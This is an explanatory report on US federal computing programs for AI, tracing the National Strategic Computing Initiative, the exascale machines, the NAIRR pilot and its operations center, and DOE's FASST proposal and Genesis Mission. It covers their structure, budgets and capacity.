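# From the National Strategic Computing Initiative to NAIRR, FASST and the Genesis Mission: US federal computing for AI

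## The National Strategic Computing Initiative and what it passed on

President Barack Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI) on July 29, 2015, by Executive Order 13702, to coordinate the US government's work on supercomputers. The government has since started other programs to supply computing power for artificial intelligence, mainly the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the Genesis Mission. NAIRR gives researchers and teachers access to computers and data. The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy program for AI in science that replaced an earlier proposal, FASST. The NSCI was meant to keep the United States ahead in scientific and military computing instead, but it involved many of the same agencies and machines.

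A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem, such as modeling the climate or the inside of a nuclear warhead. Specialists call this high-performance computing (HPC) and measure speed in flops, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is a calculation on numbers with fractional parts. A one-petaflop machine does a quadrillion (10^15) of these every second, and an exascale machine does at least a thousand times as many (10^18). According to *A New Frontier* (2022), a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, the world's fastest machine became almost 70,000 times faster over twenty years. Many recent supercomputers get most of their speed from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images, which carry out many simple calculations at once. GPUs also do most AI training, which is the main reason a supercomputing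 policy from 2015 is relevant to AI.

The two most important agencies here are the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). DOE owns the national laboratories that house the government's largest computers, which it uses for open science and for maintaining nuclear weapons. NSF pays for university research and for the computing centers that academics use.

### How the NSCI coordinated

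By 2015, the federal government had been coordinating supercomputing for more than two decades. Congress passed the High-Performance Computing Act in 1991, and the interagency program that followed still exists as NITRD (Networking and Information Technology Research and Development). In *High Performance Computing and Communications* (1994), GAO, Congress's auditor, argued for more focused management and a detailed technical agenda.

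Obama's order put the agencies under an Executive Council co-chaired by the heads of two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The order required the council to meet at least twice in the first year and let it set its own schedule after that, but the council's *National Strategic Computing Initiative Strategic Plan* (2016) committed it to meeting at least twice every year. If members could not agree, the co-chairs had to document the dispute and possible ways to resolve it. The council also had to send the president an implementation plan within 90 days and a status report each year for five years.

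Below the council, ten agencies had three kinds of role:

- DOE, the Department of Defense and NSF were the lead agencies, with the job of developing and delivering the next generation of machines. Energy took exascale simulation, Defense took data analysis, and NSF took scientific discovery, the wider research community and training.
- Two agencies did foundational research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) looked for alternatives to ordinary semiconductor computing, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on measurement.
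- NASA, the FBI, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) were deployment agencies. They were to tell designers early what their missions needed. (The 2016 plan gives their number as six, but it names only these five, as does the order.)

The order gave them five objectives:

1. Deliver a "capable exascale" system with about 100 times the performance of the 10-petaflop machines of the day, across a range of applications that the government needs.
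2. Bring the technology for modeling and simulation closer to the technology for data analysis.
3. Find, within 15 years, a way to keep improving computers after current semiconductors reach their limits.
4. Strengthen the national computing "ecosystem", including networks, software, access and the workforce.
5. Build a lasting collaboration with companies and universities so that they share in the benefits.

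The word "capable" in the first objective mattered because the Executive Council thought a machine built by 2020 could reach an exaflop on a specialized benchmark but would be expensive to power, hard to program and short of memory. It expected industry to produce a usable one by 2030 without help. The NSCI's target was the mid-2020s, so the government was trying to gain perhaps five years.

The second objective now looks prescient. Simulation starts from equations and works out how a system will behave, while data analysis starts from observations and infers something new from them. The two had developed on different hardware and software. By 2016 the council saw them converging, because simulations were producing so much data that scientists needed to analyze it as they ran, and data analysis had come to need much more computing power. The council considered software the main difficulty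 and wanted programs that would serve both. Training a neural network combines features of each. It infers patterns from data, as analysis does, but it needs an enormous amount of arithmetic on tightly connected processors, as simulation does. A laboratory that has learned to run both kinds of work on one machine has therefore solved much of the practical problem of running AI on it.

An early example was a three-year pilot in which DOE laboratories and the National Cancer Institute planned to use deep learning to screen large numbers of compounds as possible cancer drugs. Still, some of the apparent foresight about AI is hindsight, since the 2016 plan mentions AI only occasionally, mostly in this pilot and in lists of research topics. *GAO Assesses National Strategic Computing Initiative Progress* (2021), an article in the trade publication HPCwire, later described the objective's "data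 analytics" as AI.

### Whose money it was

The Executive Council could align programs, but the agencies kept their own legal powers and budgets, and Obama's order made its implementation subject to congressional appropriations. During fiscal 2016 the agencies carried out the strategy through work they had "previously planned". For fiscal 2017 the administration's NSCI request included $285 million for DOE and $33 million for NSF. The council warned in a footnote that listing a program in the plan implied neither a funding request nor a commitment to make one.

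GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) reports that ten agencies had taken steps on all 71 efforts in the 2016 plan and described most of them as ongoing. The agencies had generally received no money to implement the plan, and had counted existing programs and research that fitted its objectives. The full count is therefore weaker evidence of the initiative's effect than it sounds, since "taking steps" can mean little progress and many of the efforts might well have gone ahead without Obama's order. HPCwire named the pursuit of unbudgeted mandates as one of the initiative's biggest problems.

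Exascale was different, because DOE had money for it. The department obligated $2.2 billion, which GAO identified as the largest NSCI investment.

### The exascale machines

The exascale effort also predates the NSCI. DOE had built the first terascale and petascale supercomputers, and by 2016 parts of the department had been studying the obstacles to exascale for about a decade. HPCwire described the order as embracing an exascale initiative that had already started. The NSCI added a presidential deadline, a formal role for other agencies, and an insistence on useful performance rather than a benchmark record. It is unclear whether the machines would have come later without the NSCI.

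DOE did the work through the Exascale Computing Project, which its Office of Science ran jointly with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency. One part of the project, PathForward, paid computer companies to solve hardware problems before the government ordered the machines. DOE announced six contracts on June 15, 2017, according to the chronology in NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI)*. The federal share was $258 million, and the six companies paid 40% of the cost, or about $172 million if that means 40% of the total.

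The National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024) describes one problem that PathForward funding addressed. When PathForward began, engineers expected an exascale machine to need many tens of thousands of GPU nodes. At that scale, rare faults become frequent, and engineers were worried about silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. The projected error rate was too high for long calculations. PathForward paid for changes to the vendors' designs and methods that engineers expected to cut the rate by a large factor while using only a little extra silicon.

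The project's software teams produced more than 20 scientific applications and 80 software packages, and bundled the packages into a common collection for simulation and AI that runs on anything from a laptop to an exascale machine. Much of this software relies on programming layers that let scientists move a program from one maker's chips to another's without rewriting it. This mattered because the laboratories bought AMD GPUs for Frontier and El Capitan and Intel GPUs for Aurora. The National Science and Technology Council credits these purchases with widening the supply of AI hardware, though it is assessing a program run by its own members.

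All three machines are now running. The table gives their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that measures how fast a computer solves a huge set of linear equations, and their place in the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers.

| Machine | DOE laboratory | Reached exascale | Speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 3rd |
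| Aurora | Argonne | 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 4th |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 2nd |

They still held the top three places in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). In TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that was new to the list, entered in first place at 2.198 exaflops. The top ten had not changed by November, according to TOP500 (2026). The United States still had 163 systems on the November list and China had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But owners choose whether to submit a machine, so the list is a poor guide to what China has.

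DOE met the first objective's speed target of one exaflop (a hundred times 10 petaflops) with Frontier, well ahead of the deadline. Whether it met the "capable" part is harder to judge. El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflops, about 1% of its Linpack speed, on HPCG, a benchmark whose heavy use of memory is closer to that of many real scientific programs. LineShine's ratio is the same, so the drop is a general trait of machines at this scale rather than a particular failure of the American ones. The American machines' GPUs are an advantage for AI. LineShine, which has none, came only fourth on a benchmark that allows the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI, which El Capitan had led in November 2025.

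### From the NSCI to FACE

In June 2019 the first Trump administration set up a committee to revise the NSCI's 2016 objectives. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on Update to Strategic Computing Objectives* (2019) gives the reasons. There had been real progress toward exascale, more computing was happening across networks and close to sensors, new specialized chips had appeared, and software was not portable or durable enough. Officials also asked the public which of the old priorities the government could drop.

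The committee's update that November reduced the five objectives to three: explore new forms of digital and nondigital computing, broaden the national infrastructure, and expand partnerships. It also led to a new interagency body, the Subcommittee on Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem (FACE), which wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2020). The plan's four objectives cover computing as a shared national asset, software and data, research, and the workforce. It keeps the three categories of agency from Obama's order and adds the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to the research group.

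AI, which had been marginal in the earlier strategy, became a substantial part of the new plan, which aimed to support "AI-enhanced" work across supercomputers, commercial clouds and GPUs, and to join separate facilities through consortia and shared user agreements. The effort also lost rank within the government. The budget director had co-chaired the NSCI's council, but FACE's co-chairs came from OSTP, DOE, NSF and NOAA, and the budget office's staff were ordinary members. The yearly reports to the president had also become optional in July 2020, four months before the new plan appeared.

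The old weakness carried over into the 2020 plan. GAO found that the plan did not fully address what resources it would need or how anyone would monitor progress, and later made this one of its priority recommendations to OSTP. The National Science and Technology Council's June 2024 progress report partly addressed the problem. It showed spending in the two most relevant budget categories rising by more than 20% between fiscal 2021 and 2023, although individual agencies' figures went up and down, and described the national system as still only "loosely federated". A year later, Deelman (2025) and colleagues complained in *Science* that the United States had no long-term plan for the next era of supercomputing. That seems a little harsh on FACE, which did have a plan, but the complaint is understandable because the plan had no resources attached.

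### The COVID-19 consortium and the reserve

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the most direct trial of pooled computing. On March 22, 2020, the White House, DOE, NSF and IBM launched the COVID-19 HPC Consortium, which gave researchers anywhere in the world quick access to supercomputers for work on the pandemic. It went from idea to operation within days. The consortium grew to 43 members from government, industry and universities in the United States and abroad, which together had more than 600 petaflops of computing and over 50,000 GPUs. It supported more than 115 projects.

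The 600 petaflops, about a third of El Capitan's speed today, measures the capacity of the machines available to the consortium, not the computing time its members donated. The National Science and Technology Council says, in fairly general terms, that the projects contributed to understanding the virus and to medical supply chains. The firmer lesson is that public agencies and private companies could quickly set up a single point of access to their machines when the cause was urgent and everyone expected the arrangement to be temporary.

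Officials then tried to make the consortium permanent. In December 2020 OSTP asked for comments on a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a coalition of experts and computing providers that the government could call up in a crisis. A blueprint followed in October 2021. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSTC releases blueprint for COVID-inspired National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) compared the idea to the US Merchant Marine, the civilian fleet that can support the military in wartime. Parker (2021), then head of the government's AI office, announced the blueprint in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* and described the concept as modeled on the COVID-19 consortium. In June 2024 the progress report still referred to the Reserve as something officials had "envisioned".

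NAIRR also resembles the consortium in offering researchers computing from both agencies and companies, but the evidence that one led to the other is weaker. The National Science and Technology Council mentions the NAIRR pilot once, among examples of agencies working together, next to the National Quantum Initiative, which originated separately in a 2018 law. This makes NAIRR a parallel effort that shares some agencies with the NSCI's successors. The laboratories' exascale machines and the software written for them are a more tangible inheritance for DOE's later AI programs, though the department was already working toward most of this before 2015.

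## How the National AI Research Resource shares out computing power

NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The act directed NSF, in consultation with OSTP, to set up a task force to study whether a shared national resource for AI research was feasible and, if so, how to build one. The NAIRR Task Force had twelve members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organizations. It started work in June 2021 and produced *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). Its members thought that large companies, rich universities and national laboratories held most of the computing power and data that AI research needs, and that this limited who could do the research and what they could study.

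### The task force's plan

The members preferred a model the government already used for synchrotrons and neutron sources, large machines that scientists from many fields share. One agency acts as steward and pays for the core of the facility, and other agencies, companies and institutions pay for the experimental stations around it. The members also considered giving one agency the whole resource, but they expected it to favor its own mission and neglect researchers funded by others.

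A majority of the members wanted NSF to be NAIRR's steward. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set NAIRR's direction. A federal office with a staff of 8 to 10 would oversee the Operating Entity, an independent organization that would run NAIRR day to day. The agencies would pay universities, laboratories and companies to supply computing as "resource providers", and the Operating Entity would not own most of the computers.

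Researchers and students at US universities, nonprofits and federal agencies would get free access, and so would small businesses with certain federal grants. An agency could attach computing credits to its own research grants. Otherwise, a researcher could apply to the Operating Entity, whose staff would answer small requests (about $1,000 worth of computing) within two weeks and send larger ones to quarterly panels of reviewers. Anyone who needed more than the free allowance might be able to buy more.

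The plan's safeguards mostly cover privacy, civil rights and data security. NAIRR would have an open zone for ordinary research and a secure zone for data such as medical records. Users would take annual training, and an ethics board would help write the criteria for judging proposals. The task force also adopted the "Five Safes", a framework for handling sensitive data that covers the project, the people, the computing environment, the data and whatever leaves the system.

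The planned budget was about $2.6 billion over six years (the individual items add up to $2.65 billion). It included $2.25 billion for resource providers, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation. The government would invest $750 million in new resources every two years and keep each set for six years, so that about a third of the system would always be fairly new.

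To reach these figures, the task force looked at what one agency had spent on advanced computing between fiscal 2016 and 2021 and how far demand had exceeded supply. It concluded that serving that agency's 19,000 or so users properly would have cost over $1 billion, or about $53 million per thousand users. It then allowed for growth and other services such as data and training. The calculation assumes that the average NAIRR user needs about as much computing as the average user of existing research machines, which probably underestimated the needs of people who train large models even then.

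The plan's first target was 48 to 60 million hours on nodes with four GPUs each. That would be enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or to serve half as many people and let up to 40 teams a year work at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If the hours are per year, as the figures imply, the target equals 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs running around the clock. The task force wanted three times as much by the end of the second year.

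### How the pilot works

Today's NAIRR grew out of an optional part of the task force's plan, a pilot on existing machines that would run while the government built the full system and then wind down. NSF opened the pilot in January 2024, before Congress had authorized the full system. The pilot's mandate came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. It has a simpler version of the proposed structure, with a steering committee of contributing agencies, a program office, and working groups for allocations, the web portal and user support.

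According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners were taking part by September 2025. The partners contribute in kind. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a January 2026 guide for applicants by Dahan, Michael and colleagues, lists cloud computing from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and specialized AI hardware from Cerebras. Most of the federally supported machines are at university computing centers, though Argonne, a DOE laboratory, offers a testbed of unusual AI chips.

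Applicants must work in the United States for an eligible organization, such as a university, a nonprofit, a government agency or a small business with a federal grant. They don't need to be citizens, except for a few of the resources. The research must have an AI component, and a request then goes through these steps:

1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year. It explains the project and shows how the team calculated the computing it needs, preferably from test runs.
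2. At least two reviewers read it, in roughly monthly rounds. They judge its fit with the pilot's focus areas, its feasibility, the team's readiness and experience, the need for NAIRR in particular, and the size of the request.
3. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the successful proposals to machines. It can change the amount or offer a different machine. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from the private partners.
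4. The applicant hears within three months, and getting set up on the machine takes another one to three weeks.
5. The team uses the allocation within 12 months, reports on its progress and makes its results openly available.

Beginners can use a quicker route, which gives them up to three months on a single machine after a review of at most two weeks. This is close to what the task force had proposed for small requests. The ethics side of the plan is less evident in the pilot, because none of the published review criteria concerns privacy or civil rights. Security and privacy protections differ between resources, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whereas the task force wanted uniform rules within each zone. DOE and NIH co-lead NAIRR Secure, a separate program for sensitive data, according to Columbia University Information Technology's *National Artificial Intelligence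 Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*.

The NAIRR Pilot requires little reporting from projects. In its first call in 2024, it expected projects to finish within six months. It asked for updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, then a three-page final report. It also publishes each project's abstract and the name of its leader.

An allocation comes with no research money, so applicants need existing funding. This limits how much NAIRR can help the poorly funded researchers it is meant for. It also exposes the program to cuts elsewhere in NSF. The agency began a mass termination of grants in April 2025, including some on AI, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

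### What a project receives

One of the larger projects is MIST, a set of models that researchers at the University of Michigan built to speed up the search for energy storage materials. Blockchain News, a trade site, reports that they used a cluster of 40 NVIDIA GPUs and 200,000 GPU hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne. The Polaris time alone equals 40 GPUs running for about seven months. It is unclear how much of this computing power came through NAIRR.

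Requests for teaching can be much smaller. To show how the accounting works, Dahan and colleagues give a hypothetical request for a class of 150 students. Each student needs an online programming notebook for 6 hours a week over 18 weeks, which comes to 16,200 hours for the class. The supplier, Vocareum, charges by the student, so the request is for 150 units. For a final project, each student also needs half of an A100, a powerful NVIDIA GPU, for 10 hours a week over two weeks. That comes to 3,000 hours on Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University. Jetstream2 charges 32 credits an hour for half an A100, so the request is for 96,000 credits.

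Jetstream2 has 360 A100s, so the whole class's final project would occupy all of them for just over four hours.

### Capacity and demand

The pilot's total capacity is hard to determine. The table totals the NVIDIA GPUs that Dahan and colleagues list for the main federally supported machines, starting with the newest type.

| GPU type | Machines | Total |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and Grace Hopper | Vista (608), DeltaAI (456), Expanse AI (136), Bridges-2 (80), Anvil AI (80) | 1,360 |
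| A100 | Delta (400), Jetstream2 (360), Anvil (64), Lonestar6 (48) | 872 |
| A40 | Delta (400) | 400 |
| V100 | Bridges-2 (264), Expanse (208) | 472 |
| RTX 5000 | Frontera (360) | 360 |

The total is 3,464 GPUs, roughly a seventh of what the task force's first target implies. The comparison is crude because an H100 does far more work in an hour than the older chips, and the table leaves out the companies' contributions and the specialized AI hardware. On the other hand, NAIRR users share these machines with other researchers. In *The NAIRR Pilot*, CSET, a Georgetown University research center, tried to estimate the computing available in April 2024. It found that only part of Delta was open to NAIRR users and could not tell how large that part was.

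Demand exceeded supply from the start. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reported more than 150 requests in the first open call for computing. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first 35 awards in May, which suggests that fewer than one in four requests succeeded. NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that 50 projects had received positive reviews but that there were not yet enough resources for them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects*.

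The odds of approval then improved. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists totals of more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, an approval rate of at most 58%, though some of the other requests may still have been under review.

By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects since the pilot's launch. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, possibly because it includes classes. NSF says thousands of people have benefited, which is still far below the task force's first target of 50,000 users.

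These are all measures of access. The task force also wanted an independent evaluator to compare NAIRR's results with what would have happened without it. A count of projects isn't enough for that comparison, because some of the 800 teams would presumably have found computing elsewhere.

### The operations center and its budget

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended laying the foundations for a lasting NAIRR, and NSF opened a competition that September for an organization to run it. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

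The center will build a single national portal, coordinate the resource providers, connect data and software to the computing, and train and support users. It will also take over suitable functions from the pilot. Under NSF's terms, the center cannot spend the award on research projects, buying or running the main hardware, or competitions to choose new resources. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months and could renew the award for another five years.

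The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of the $60 million a year that the task force wanted for the Operating Entity. This comparison is fairer than one with the task force's full plan of about $440 million a year, because most of that money was for resource providers, which the center isn't meant to fund. The award and the $60 million still don't cover quite the same work, since the task force's figure included $15 million a year for internal research and development, and the separately funded pilot teams will go on doing some of the work for now.

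The money for computers comes from other budgets. For example, NSF is paying for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a $457 million project led by the Texas center. Dan Stanzione, the center's head, expects the facility to provide the computing that NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". But it will serve all of science, so only part of its cost counts as spending on NAIRR. NSF's entire Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which oversees NAIRR, awarded about $245 million in fiscal 2024, while the task force had wanted $375 million a year for NAIRR's resource providers alone.

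On August 4, 2026, NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to expand access to computing. The hubs are a separate program with their own funding, but the operations center will coordinate with them.

At the start of 2026, no law had formally established NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act would do so. The House Science Committee passed the bill in 2024 and members reintroduced it in 2025, according to the committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January. Without such a law, NAIRR depends on NSF's priorities and on what its partners choose to give. NSF's terms make the center's continued funding conditional on NAIRR's priorities, the center's performance and the "availability of funds".

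### Dependence on the donors

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, commented on the task force's plans in 2021 with another institute, Data & Society. AI Now has argued that a NAIRR built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies whose dominance it is supposed to offset. A laboratory with free credits may write its software around one company's services and train its students on them, then have to pay full price when the credits run out. Researchers may also hesitate to criticize a company that supplies their computing.

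The pilot's record partly supports this. In January 2026, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud were all "on pause" as NAIRR resources. All three are leading suppliers of AI computing, and public researchers can't plan a long project around a donation that may stop. Antypas reported that the largest computing awards involved industry and DOE, so companies also matter more at that scale.

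NSF replies that the partnership gives researchers a much richer range of resources and expertise than the government could offer alone. This is clearly true of proprietary models, since no public supercomputer can replace access to them. Most projects also do not depend on companies. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had used agency resources and 172 had used industry ones, with some using both. Applicants can also hide their proposals from private partners, which gives some protection to anyone studying those companies.

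I doubt a purely public NAIRR would solve the problem either, because nearly all the GPUs in the federally supported machines come from NVIDIA. But public ownership does provide control over who uses the machines and for how long. The criticism is therefore most convincing as an argument for a larger public core, so that researchers could treat the donations as an extra. There is much less evidence on whether NAIRR users become tied to one cloud.

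### What NAIRR owes to the NSCI

NAIRR and the NSCI involve many of the same agencies and share a weakness. In both, an interagency committee sets the direction while each agency keeps its own budget. The main difference is that the NSCI coordinated agencies, while NAIRR gives computing time directly to researchers and teachers.

Congress ordered the plan for NAIRR after universities had pushed for it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI campaigned for a "national research cloud" before the 2020 act passed, and its co-director, Fei-Fei Li, later sat on the task force. NAIRR awards computer time through short, reviewed proposals, as NSF's academic supercomputing program, now called ACCESS, already did. ACCESS still allocates some of the same machines.

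NAIRR has a few links to the NSCI's successors. Lynne Parker, who announced the blueprint for the National Strategic Computing Reserve, co-chaired the task force until August 2022. The task force also wanted NAIRR's managers to hold back 5 to 10% of its resources for emergencies and other unusual needs, and gave the research response to COVID-19 as its example.

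## How the Department of Energy builds AI computing: from FASST to the Genesis Mission

NAIRR gives researchers time on machines that belong to many organizations. Through its AI programs, DOE is mainly trying to make its own supercomputers, and the laboratories around them, useful for AI. The Biden administration proposed the first of these programs, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in 2024, but it never got its own funding. The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with many of the same aims.

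### The FASST proposal

FASST came out of several years of planning at the national laboratories. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, an Argonne presentation, Rick Stevens describes consultations between 2019 and 2022 that involved more than 1,300 researchers. The planners organized the 2022 workshops around six uses of AI, including automated discovery, software engineering, the control of complex systems, and foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

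Stevens argued that private companies would not meet DOE's scientific and security needs on their own, and that a government that wanted to regulate AI would need expertise independent of the industry. Stevens also thought the government had paid too much attention to reducing AI's risks and too little to using it.

The technical plan was to train two foundation models, one for open science and one for national security, on a mixture of scientific data, ordinary text and computer code. Scientists would then tune them for particular jobs, such as designing a material or running an experiment. DOE would train the models on its exascale machines and again use "co-design", the exascale program's practice of having hardware and software teams work together from the start.

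DOE published its roadmap in July 2024. As the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood describe it, FASST had four parts:

- Data: put the laboratories' classified and unclassified datasets into a form that AI models can learn from.
- Computing: build more energy-efficient AI supercomputers, partly with companies.
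- Models: develop safe and trustworthy models for science, and study how large AI systems behave.
- Applications: use the models for problems such as batteries, fusion and the power grid.

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced the Department of Energy AI Act six days earlier. According to Utility Dive, the bill set a budget of $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. It also provided for a network of AI research clusters, a program to evaluate AI's security risks, and yearly reports to Congress on spending and results. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025, and even if it had, DOE would have needed Congress to appropriate the money each year. FASST never got beyond planning, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

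Much of FASST's content survived in the Genesis Mission, which also prepares scientific data, builds AI supercomputers, develops models for science and relies on companies. Congress provided some money for this work in its July 2025 budget law. According to IFP, the nuclear weapons agency got $115 million and DOE's civilian work on AI in science got $150 million. The total is about 11% of what the AI Act would have authorized for a single year.

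Less of the part about trustworthy AI carried over into Genesis. The executive order behind the program has detailed rules on cybersecurity, classified data and the vetting of users, but nothing comparable on how AI models behave. One of the program's model-building teams does still work on safety and security.

### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary carries out the mission within DOE, while the president's science adviser leads it overall and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs it day to day. The order set these deadlines, nearly all of them for the energy secretary:

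| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| February 22, 2026 (90 days) | Identify computing, storage and networks that the mission can use |
| March 24, 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22, 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
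| August 21, 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 (1 year) | Report to the president, and again every year |

The science adviser then had 30 days to review the list of challenges and start expanding it with other agencies.

Most of these tasks were to produce lists, plans and reviews. Only the August deadline concerned a working system, which DOE had to "seek to" demonstrate if it had the money. Lockwood points out that the order told the department to identify computing resources but did not tell it to buy any.

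DOE named 26 challenges, ranging from fusion energy and particle accelerators to digitizing eighty years of nuclear records. IFP found that most came from projects already under way at the laboratories. It argued that 26 goals were too many for a program that the order compares to the Manhattan Project, which had a single goal. In July 2026, the White House brought in other agencies and added challenges in areas such as childhood cancer, veterans' health and space data.

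### The platform, the cloud and the models

The program centers on the American Science and Security Platform. Under the order, it should offer supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents that can run research tasks, simulation and design tools, foundation models for particular sciences, access to data, and equipment for automated experiments.

DOE demonstrated the platform on July 22, 2026, a month before the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), a researcher signs in once with an account from their own institution, chooses a commercial or other model through the "Model Access Gateway", and gets a digital key that lets their programs use it, without having to arrange a separate purchase. They can then connect the model to simulation software, laboratory datasets and their own tools.

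Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge called the single sign-on both a technical and an administrative challenge. It also addresses the old problem of poor connections between federal computing systems. The demonstration was a recorded video, which organizers played after several delays. It provides reasonable evidence that the parts exist, but little evidence of how well they work for scientists with real problems.

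The American Science Cloud supplies much of the underlying infrastructure. A March 2026 Department of Energy presentation shows it as a set of shared services on top of the laboratories' supercomputers, data stores and commercial clouds. Some services find and move data, some store and tune models, and others run training jobs or coordinate agents. A team could, for instance, find data at one laboratory, train a model on it at a second and use an agent to plan an experiment at a third. The presentation lists 17 initial infrastructure partners, including the main supercomputing centers, DOE's research network and a fusion facility.

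Argonne leads the other main piece, the Transformational AI Models Consortium. It has teams for data preparation, model evaluation, reasoning across different types of data, agents, safety and security, and "AI self improvement". They write reusable software for the scientists who work on the challenges. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), the consortium aims to build self-improving models for several fields of science and engineering. DOE awarded the consortium $30 million in December 2025, and gave the American Science Cloud $40 million across four laboratories.

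IFP doubts that DOE should build new models without a clear reason, because companies have led in scientific AI. It suggests that a government model could be worthwhile if anyone could download it, or if it drew on knowledge that only the laboratories have. That seems right, and it fits the platform's design, which lets scientists use a company's model when it works better.

### Lux and the other machines

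DOE is also adding machines. Its March presentation lists three as partnerships with companies: Lux at Oak Ridge, with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, with NVIDIA and Oracle's cloud business. Lockwood puts Lux and Equinox at about 10,000 GPUs each, which he calls "modest". Each would still have nearly three times as many GPUs as the main federally supported machines in the NAIRR pilot combined, and the GPUs would be newer.

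When DOE announced the machines in October 2025, it expected Lux in early 2026 and Equinox in the first half of that year. It planned 100,000 GPUs for Solstice. Lockwood's notes, which cover events up to at least mid-March 2026, still describe all three as future deployments.

Discovery, which will succeed Frontier at Oak Ridge and was due for delivery in 2028, is closer to an ordinary government purchase. In such a purchase, a laboratory sets out its requirements years ahead, may pay companies to develop the technology (as DOE did through PathForward), and then owns the machine for its working life. Under DOE's timeline, Frontier runs into a sixth year. The laboratory gets a computer suited to its work and full control over who uses it, but it has to find most of the money early and commit to a design long before the machine is running.

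Oak Ridge leases and operates Lux, and the supplier shares the investment. Under a lease, the supplier can pay for the hardware first and recover the cost over time, so the laboratory can start sooner and with less money. Lux also saves development time by using the MI355X, a GPU that AMD already sells. Starting quickly suits AI, where a chip can seem outdated after two or three years.

A laboratory that leases a computer has to keep up the payments from budgets that Congress sets each year, and it may have nothing to keep when the lease ends. A company that shares the investment may also want something in return, such as part of the computing time. The number of GPUs is then a poor measure of what public researchers get, and the contract terms matter more. Ownership still looks safer for long-running science and weapons work.

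### What the $5 billion contains

In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presented the sum as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies. It did not break the total down by agency. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, and the trade site GovConWire give some of the amounts:

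| Agency | Announced contribution |
|---|---|
| Defense | Over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027 |
| NSF | $380 million for automated laboratories, over $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets |
| DOE | Over $250 million for research awards |
| NASA | Over $100 million over the next few years (an estimate) |

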